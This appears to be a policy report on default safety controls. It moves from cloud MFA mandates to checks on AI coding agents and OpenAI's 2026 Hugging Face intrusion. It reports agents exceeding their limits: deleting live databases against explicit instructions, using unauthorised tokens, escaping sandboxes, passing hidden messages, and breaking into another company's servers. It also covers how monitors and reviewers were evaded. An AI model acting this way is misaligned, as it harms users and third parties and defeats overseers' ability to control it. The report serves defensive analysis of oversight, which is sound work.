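Cloud suppliers have gone beyond changing a default and made multi-factor authentication (MFA) compulsory for many business customers. Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, is the clearest example of a supplier doing this after its customers were harmed. A breach in May 2024 affected dozens of them. Two months later Snowflake let administrators require MFA, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*. It made MFA the default for new accounts from October 2024 and promised to block password-only logins by November 2025, as part of a voluntary pledge to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Snowflake.

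Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would make MFA compulsory for Azure, its cloud service. By March 2025 it had finished the first phase, which covered the websites administrators use to manage their systems, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). Microsoft publicly justified the requirement with research into account attacks in general, so there is less reason to attribute it to a particular breach than there is with Snowflake.

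Other deadlines slipped considerably:

| Supplier and users | First timetable | Latest timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, administrators' websites | From the second half of 2024 | Finished by March 2025 |
| Google Cloud, company accounts with a Google password | Early 2025 | From 20 October 2026 for existing customers |
| Google Cloud, company accounts that log in through another service | End of 2025 | To be announced |
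| Snowflake, everyone who logs in with a password | November 2025 | August–October 2026 |

Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the latest extension, from August to October 2026, to customer feedback that the earlier steps were too complex. Part of the difficulty is that many "users" are programs that log in automatically and can't confirm a login on a phone. Snowflake had to give customers another way to connect these programs before it could stop them from using passwords.

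### Why the suppliers acted

Blaster and the Snowflake breach each came just before the supplier changed its default settings, and both suppliers could have acted earlier. Microsoft declared security its top priority in January 2002, but the firewall in Windows XP was still off by default when Blaster struck 19 months later. The direct losses fell mainly on customers, but the publicity also harmed the suppliers, much as making them liable for a small share of the losses would have.

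Google's automatic enrolment of users in two-step verification and Microsoft's default block on macros both followed years of ordinary account theft and malware, with no single disaster just before them. Harm to customers therefore doesn't fully explain either change. A better explanation for Google's is that the second step had become easier, since users could by then tap a prompt instead of typing a code. Microsoft seems to have concluded that its warning about macros had failed.

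Suppliers hesitated to switch blocking on by default mostly because of support costs and the fear of losing customers. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* acknowledged that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break". A contributor to NANOG (2003) expected Microsoft's new firewall default to cause trouble for internet providers' helpdesks, which would have to take calls about it.

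Government pressure had some influence in the later cases. Kim mentioned a US executive order requiring federal agencies to use multi-factor authentication, but the order did not apply to Gmail users. Snowflake's pledge set a public deadline, which the company missed.

Suppliers can also see how their products behave across millions of users, and few false alarms would be a good reason to switch a block on. This may plausibly have been Google's reason, since it chose accounts that it expected to move over smoothly. But Google and Microsoft published figures on attacks and adoption and said little about how many people they had wrongly stopped. Microsoft previewed its macro block for nearly three months, but complaints still led it to withdraw the block.

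### Exemptions and market power

Exemptions leave gaps in most of these defaults. The macro block does not cover Office on Macs, phones or the web, and Microsoft's Project software got it only in August 2024. Snowflake still allows password-only logins to trial accounts. Microsoft says an Azure administrator can postpone the MFA requirement if users can't sign in. Some of these exceptions are sensible, because being locked out of its own systems can hurt a company as much as an attack.

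The largest exemptions often go to customers who could switch to another supplier. According to Google Cloud, companies already using it can delay the requirement by 90 days or opt out entirely. Bulk senders, who need to reach Gmail users whether or not they buy anything from Google, do not have these options. Google is also strict with administrators of Workspace, its office software. Those who cannot turn on two-step login must have their administrator rights removed, according to Google's *About 2SV enforcement for admins*.

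A few firms can impose a safety rule on much of the internet without the consultation or appeals that a regulator would normally have to offer. It is also unclear who counts as a bulk sender under Google's and Yahoo's email rules. Google sets the threshold at about 5,000 messages a day, but Mailgun, which sells email services, reports that Yahoo's Marcel Becker said anyone who regularly sends mass email should consider themselves a bulk sender. In a Mailgun survey, 37% of senders did not know about the rules.

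A default can also give the supplier that sets it an advantage over competitors. Microsoft's firewall change gave users a free firewall, but rival makers then had to persuade them to replace one that was already running. When Microsoft announced the change in 2003, one network operator asked how long it would be before those rivals sued. Also, the more people rely on the same block, the more people a mistake in it can affect, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

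## How the actions of AI agents are checked today

Companies that make AI coding agents are now changing their defaults too, partly because users click through approval prompts much as they clicked through Office's macro warnings. These agents write software, run commands on a computer and may manage a live product's databases. An agent can delete one of those databases in seconds, long before anyone reads a log.

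### One deletion, five checks

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why the test version of a booking website has stopped working. The agent wrongly concludes that an old database is the cause and prepares a command to delete it, although the database holds live bookings.

An agent's permissions are the first check on its actions. The agent acts with the logins and access tokens it has, and if those only allow it to read a database, a command to change the database fails.

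The next check is the sandbox, which limits what an agent can do. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. To delete a database on another company's servers, it has to ask to act outside the sandbox. The sandbox wouldn't protect a database stored as a file inside the folder. The code editor Zed turns on its agent sandbox for all users and has the operating system enforce it, so the limits don't depend on the agent following instructions.

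When an agent asks to act outside its sandbox, the request goes either to the user for approval or to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that can refuse it. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the coding tool runs commands on an approved list immediately, runs others in the sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer can allow an action, tell the agent to try something else, or ask the user.

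Finally, a log records what happened. OpenAI keeps such records for its own coding agents to help explain their behaviour.

| Check | Effect on the deletion | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It fails if the agent's login cannot delete | Preventive, a hard block |
| Sandbox | It cannot reach the database from inside | Preventive, a hard block until someone lets the agent out |
| Approval prompt | It waits for the user to click | Preventive, a soft stop |
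| Automated reviewer | The reviewer allows or refuses it | Preventive, hard for the agent, though the user can often overrule it |
| Log | Someone can read about it later | Detective |

### Why approval prompts wear out

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

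As with the drug warnings that doctors override, these rates don't prove carelessness. If 1 prompt in 720 concerned a harmful action, a perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful actions would still approve 99.9% of prompts. Measuring attention requires showing users a command they ought to refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

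The testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer protecting a real business would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace the prompts. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss because every tester had equally little at stake, although those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Users who see many harmless prompts learn to click through them, much as doctors do after many false alarms. Reading every prompt carefully almost never changes the answer, and at ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take two hours. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click had a similar problem, but the warnings arrived all at once.

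Many users eventually turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using its command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit in OpenAI's internal traffic. Asking users for approval too often can therefore leave a company with less protection than asking them rarely.

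Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The newsletter describes this more favourably, as a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder commented that experienced users did not intervene much more often. If the change is deliberate, these users have moved from a preventive control to a detective one. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it comes too late when an agent deletes a database in a single command.

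### Automated review

OpenAI released its automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of these refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

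With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI estimates that, overall, sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than before.

It also matters how many bad actions a reviewer catches, because one that approved everything would interrupt people even less. In tests on invented cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached, for example by doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI warns that testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and that the reviewer does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

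The decision rule for blocking shows how much these numbers change the case for a check. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that this action is one of the 720 that leave the sandbox. The table is only a rough guide because it combines OpenAI's counts with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment.

| | Prompt, user as attentive as the testers | Prompt, perfectly attentive user | Automated review |
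|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions held up | 719 | 719 | About 6 |
| Chance of stopping the harmful one | 13.6% | 100% | 90% |
| Unrecoverable loss that justifies the check | 5,300 × the cost of a prompt | 719 × the cost of a prompt | 7 × the cost of a wrong refusal |

The automated reviewer stops harmful actions far more often than a typical tester would and holds up far less work. A wrong refusal does little harm, because the agent usually just tries another approach. Adding a human check gained very little in Anthropic's experiment, where the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Asking a person to approve an action can still be worthwhile when a company could lose the only copy of its bookings.

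The reviewer's designers still have to trade off false alarms against missed harm. Anthropic uses two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage clears most of them, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, adding it raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

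If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, the second stage avoids about 810 wrong refusals for every 0.1 harmful actions that it lets through. That is a good trade unless an average harmful action does more damage than about 7,800 wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal led only to a ten-cent retry, that damage would be about $780, and a deleted live database could easily cost more. However, many wrong refusals together do more than cause retries. After 20 refusals in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user, who must click through prompts again. With the fast filter alone, an agent doing harmless work would reach that point after roughly 235 actions.

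In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. It might, for instance, treat a developer's request to "clean up the old test data" as permission to delete the database in the worked example. Anthropic therefore does not recommend the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

Evidence from real use is encouraging but weaker than the experiment's. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

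Outside testers have also examined the reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that Anthropic's reviewer missed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with the reviewer on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using OpenAI's reviewer. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without a reviewer, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

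Suppliers now switch these reviewers on by default. Cursor did so for new users in June 2026, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* by Gomes and McPeak. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Anthropic followed on 14 August for individual and small-team plans and stopped charging those users for the extra computing. It gave large companies longer to review the change.

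The suppliers mostly justify automated review by the failure of prompts, not by a particular accident. Of the six candidate triggers, the best fit is that blocking has become less disruptive. AI models can now judge actions in context well enough to refuse dangerous ones without constantly stopping harmless work, and the suppliers then spread this blocking through their default settings.

### Replit, July 2025

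Replit lets people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

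Lemkin had not realised that the app used one database for both development and live data, or that the agent had direct access to it. The "code freeze" he had declared was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. After the deletion, the agent told him that the data was unrecoverable, but he later restored it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin said that the deleted data was real but the app was only a demonstration, which makes the loss smaller than some headlines implied.

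Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Within 72 hours he had announced separate databases for development and live data, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as standard for all new apps.

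According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. This is a hard block on the action that caused the loss. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, which is a soft stop.

### PocketOS, April 2026

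PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on Friday 24 April 2026. He wrote the account before the company got its data back.

The agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its user to delete live data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

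The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account, which agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and it recovered the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane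 confirmed the recovery.

Before the accident, Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect at once. Afterward, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions and to the backups.

In the decision rule, the delay raises the recoverable share of the loss from perhaps zero to nearly one. It applies to every deletion, so nobody has to work out which ones are mistakes, and delaying an intended deletion adds little more than two days of storage costs. Recovery still depends on somebody noticing the mistake within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a company might not notice a missing archive for months.

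The supplier responded to each accident with a specific change within about a week. Neither change required new technology, since companies had long kept test and live data apart and Railway already had the delay on its website. The accident seems to have given the company a reason to act, as with Citigroup's missing limit in London. But both accidents became famous on social media, and Crane lists several earlier ones involving Cursor that attracted less attention. The two cases show that a supplier can make such changes after a public failure, but they are weaker evidence of how often suppliers do.

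Crane also argued that written rules for an agent cannot be the only layer of safety. Both agents broke their instructions, and each later produced a text admitting it. These admissions are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did. For preventing a repeat, it is more useful to know that both agents had access their tasks did not require.

### How many organisations block

No survey reliably shows how many organisations can block an AI agent's actions and how many only monitor them. The closest is a vendor's survey that Krishna (2026) reports in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* for JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems. In six months, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25%, while the share that let AI systems take such actions with no human involved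 rose from 11% to 26%.

JumpCloud benefits if these figures worry people, and six months is a short time for such a large change. The figures also don't show that blocking declined. A company that replaced approval prompts with an automated reviewer, possibly a better preventive control, could give the same answer about human involvement as a company that switched the prompts off and gained nothing.

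Public software projects offer a more direct measurement, though of a different check. Amplifying looked at 230 code changes written by AI agents and accepted by established projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human review. The sample is small. Skipping review there is also less risky than letting an agent delete live data unchecked, because a project can usually reverse a bad code change.

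This evidence, together with ISACA's statement that most companies can log AI actions but not stop them, suggests that preventive checks are common in the leading coding tools and patchy elsewhere. The new defaults cover only actions that pass through those tools, so they do not cover an agent that a company builds itself and connects to its payment or customer systems.

### What a human check requires

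Counting human approvals also assumes that the person approving can tell a good action from a bad one. Passi and Singh (2026) dispute this assumption in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they argue that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread.

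The primer examines three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a talk on the same work, Singh argues that oversight should not be a burden on individual users and that organisations should provide training, clear accountability, rights to audit and real authority to pause or redirect an agent. Anthropic's experiment supports the central point, since its testers had the authority to refuse the dangerous command and most approved it. However, one laboratory is a narrow base for conclusions about all agents, and the measures Singh proposes cost more than a prompt.

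Even a careful user might have learned little from an approval prompt before the PocketOS deletion. The command identified the storage volume by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't indicate that it held live data. Someone who believed the agent was working on the test version could have read the whole command and still approved it. Railway could identify the volume from its own systems and was in a much better position than the user to delay the deletion.

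## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what OpenAI changed afterwards

Replit and Railway each repaired a control after an agent deleted one customer's database. OpenAI had a more serious accident in July 2026, when its agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since changed how it trains, tests and releases its most capable models, and it published dates for most of the changes. That makes the case a useful test of whether an accident can trigger preventive controls, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI.

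### The intrusion

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a software flaw. An internal research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release, drove most of the activity. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI had left out several safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do.

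Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in them were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Some reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Many had found the right answer days earlier but kept going because, judging by their written reasoning, they wrongly expected the test to check how they had obtained it.

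The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report. The report also describes a break-in at one other service, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counted four others. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

### Warnings from late May

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

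| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
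| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared internal service | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and blocks the known route, then resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a different route | None |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials and break into its systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
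| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its alert with the intrusion | It tells Hugging Face, then the public |

Detection worked several times, but the response was too weak or too slow. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, correctly identified its source and let the test continue. On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters after the alert but before the first attempt to stop them. The recoverable share of the loss, r in the decision rule for blocking, was therefore low.

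The repair on 5 July was preventive, but it failed. OpenAI blocked the route that the agents had used, and they found another the day after testing resumed. Blocking one known route gave little protection because the agents kept searching for a way out.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had a detective control that might have helped. Its chain-of-thought monitors are AI systems that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

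OpenAI found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and a detector usually looks good when its designers test it on an accident they have just studied. A page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received the alert in June did not stop the test.

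Other safeguards were available. In preliminary tests, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. Giving the model the instructions and software that customers use cut its tendency to attack surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

OpenAI had a monitor that could page staff but had not connected it, so a lack of technology cannot explain the gap. Target had similarly left its automatic malware deletion switched off. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters that refuse hacking tasks, because the test would have measured nothing with them on. That reason does not apply to the monitor, which would not have affected the agents' results.

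### What OpenAI changed, by date

After the intrusion, OpenAI strengthened both its detective and its preventive controls. The change was not simply a move from detection to prevention, because the sandbox that failed was already a preventive control. The table draws on OpenAI's announcements, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra, later named GPT-6 Astra, is the model OpenAI was preparing to release at the time.

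| Date in 2026 | Change | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | Blocks the test, cuts off network access and shuts down the research model | Preventive |
| 7 August | Pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements | Preventive |
| 7 August | Monitors all use of Astra as an agent | Detective |
| Announced 18 August | Pauses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Preventive, but temporary |
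| Announced 18 August | Adds several layers of isolation between risky research work and the internet | Preventive |
| Announced 18 August | Requires monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Detective |
| Announced 18 August | Expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Detective, with a deadline for the response |
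| 1 September | Announces monitors for Astra that stop suspicious activity automatically | Preventive if the stop comes before the harm |
| 16 September | Publishes a framework for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by models | Detective |
| 23 October | Announces offline training environments | Preventive |
| 9 November | Introduces Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs | Preventive for whatever the agent would have done next |
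| 18 November | Describes automatic pauses for research models that reach the internet | Preventive for whatever follows the first connection |

The clearest trend is that staff had less and less discretion over whether to stop an agent. In June the on-call staff could let a suspicious test continue if they saw no need to stop it. From August they were expected to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. By November the software stopped some activities automatically.

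### From a 30-minute rule to automatic stops

Under the August rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors detect the problem.

Whether an hour is good enough depends on which act counts as the harm. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. If the harm is the first forbidden connection, the rule is detective, because the connection has already happened. The same rule could have been preventive if the harm is the break-in, which came three days later. A faster agent would leave less time, and OpenAI has said its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

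A second escape tested the August arrangements on 20 September. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours.

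This response was much faster than the one in July, when 12 days passed between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI connecting its alert with the Hugging Face intrusion. But it was still far slower than one would expect from a 30-minute limit. The monitor and the first responder were quick, and most of the delay came between the start of the check and the stop. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

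The later changes rely less on human decisions. In October OpenAI ended live internet access during the training of its most capable models, which now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). An agent can look things up in the copy but can't send anything to a real website. This hard block works without having to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The drawback is that the copy will sometimes be out of date or incomplete.

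OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates Control Room to 9 November. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It acts on the central system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the instruction. If staff again took two and a half hours to decide, a faster switch would save almost no time. The automatic pause matters more because, when a research model reaches the internet, it takes effect without staff having to decide.

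Output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. A fault in Control Room should therefore halt the work, unlike the disabled switch at Buncefield, which let the tank keep filling. OpenAI has accepted that this will cause some unnecessary stops, which is reasonable for research that it can restart.

### Where the blocks are weaker

The strictest isolation applies only during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. Employees use a model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then depends more on the model's training, on filters and on monitoring. A model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it, so the review becomes the main barrier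 between a contained model and the company's own systems.

Astra's automatic stops don't always end a customer's task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that people using ChatGPT or its coding product may be asked to review a paused action before the task continues. They could approve the action without checking it, as others have done with approval prompts, although they should see this prompt less often. When another company's software uses the model directly, the task stops.

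The isolation is also imperfect. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new training environment. They found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Finding such gaps itself is much better for a company than learning of them from a victim, but the results make it unwise to rely on isolation alone. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

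### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though the amount varies substantially between kinds of work. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is a little too broad because the percentage is relative to the computing used to run those models, not all of OpenAI's computing.

The decision rule for blocking compares costs only for acts that a control flags. A monitor that checks everything an agent does also has a standing cost, even in a year with no alerts. Let I be the cost of running the monitored models, d the amount by which monitoring lowers the chance of an intrusion, and L the loss from one. Leaving false alarms aside, monitoring is worthwhile when

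dL > 0.2I

To use invented figures, suppose a company spends $50 million a year running these models, so that monitoring adds $10 million and halves the chance of an intrusion.

| Estimated chance of an intrusion without monitoring | Reduction from monitoring (d) | Loss that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1 percentage point | More than $1 billion |
| 20% a year | 10 percentage points | More than $100 million |

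An accident can change this decision by making managers raise their estimate of the risk, even if the monitor is no cheaper or more accurate than before. Pachocki's explanation fits this, since a company that underestimates its model will also undervalue the monitor.

The pauses probably cost more than the computing. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August.

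False alarms are another drawback, and they may become a larger share of all stops as models improve. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried 56% of the time, and Astra never did. If half of a monitor's alerts were correct and harmful acts then became 100 times rarer while false alarms stayed as frequent, only about 1% of alerts would be correct. The monitor could still be worth running because a single intrusion can do so much damage, but customers would mostly experience it as an interruption. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work.

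### The accident or the new model?

OpenAI says it made its August changes because of both the intrusion and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

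News reports divided the credit differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the changes to both developments, while Fortune described the training pause as following the intrusion. The dates and the scope of each change allow a finer division:

- The shutdowns of 20–25 July came about two weeks before the Astra finding, which OpenAI said rested on evaluations from "the past few days". The accident is the only one of the two reasons that can explain them.
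- The monitoring requirement for training and tests covers models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one step below Critical. The intrusion explains this better, because the model behind it was of similar scale.
- The extra requirement to monitor all of Astra's work with tools took effect on 7 August, and OpenAI tied it directly to the model's capabilities.
- The two-week pause fits either explanation. OpenAI cited both in August, and in September described the pause as following the intrusion.
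- The offline environments came a month after the second escape. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links them to a series of incidents.

The Critical threshold does not clearly match any of the six candidate triggers. It resembles a mandate because it required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether its own model met it and is now rewriting it. The threshold still seems to have had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

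OpenAI would probably have put strict controls on Astra even without the intrusion. But it would have had less reason to extend them to weaker research models that it never planned to release, such as the one that caused the damage. The intrusion therefore seems to have led OpenAI to apply the controls to more models and introduce some of them earlier.

The two explanations also share a cause. Models had become good enough at hacking to escape the old sandbox, and the same progress brought Astra close to the threshold. Treating the escape and Astra's progress as separate triggers could exaggerate the effect either would have had alone.

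Most escapes probably had much less effect on OpenAI's controls. California's attorney general alleges at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents left their testing environments, according to EconoTimes, and the long pauses described here followed two of them. The warnings in May and June changed little, like those at Buncefield, where one tank's gauge stuck 14 times before the explosion. OpenAI responded more strongly in July because the escape had publicly harmed another company. The September escape caused little harm, but OpenAI still stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, which suggests that the July accident had made it less tolerant of further escapes.

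OpenAI paid for the changes itself and presented them as its own decision, although legislators have proposed several bills since July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes a stricter requirement, that developers document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would be a preventive control if somebody could refuse permission to continue, but for now OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

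### Other laboratories

Anthropic and Google are the obvious but imperfect comparisons for OpenAI, because both could learn from its accident and because Axios reported that other leading laboratories also faced scrutiny over models that had escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing.

The intrusion is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's switch to automated review by default, which came soon afterwards. Cursor had made the same change before the intrusion, and Anthropic's switch applied to customers' agents, not its own internal tests.

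The best outside evidence on Anthropic's internal controls is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

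METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review describes Anthropic's position in July, so it cannot show whether the company changed its controls in response to the intrusion. It does suggest that Anthropic's monitoring could be better. Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities also stops being valid as models improve, and OpenAI had just underestimated what one of its own models could do.

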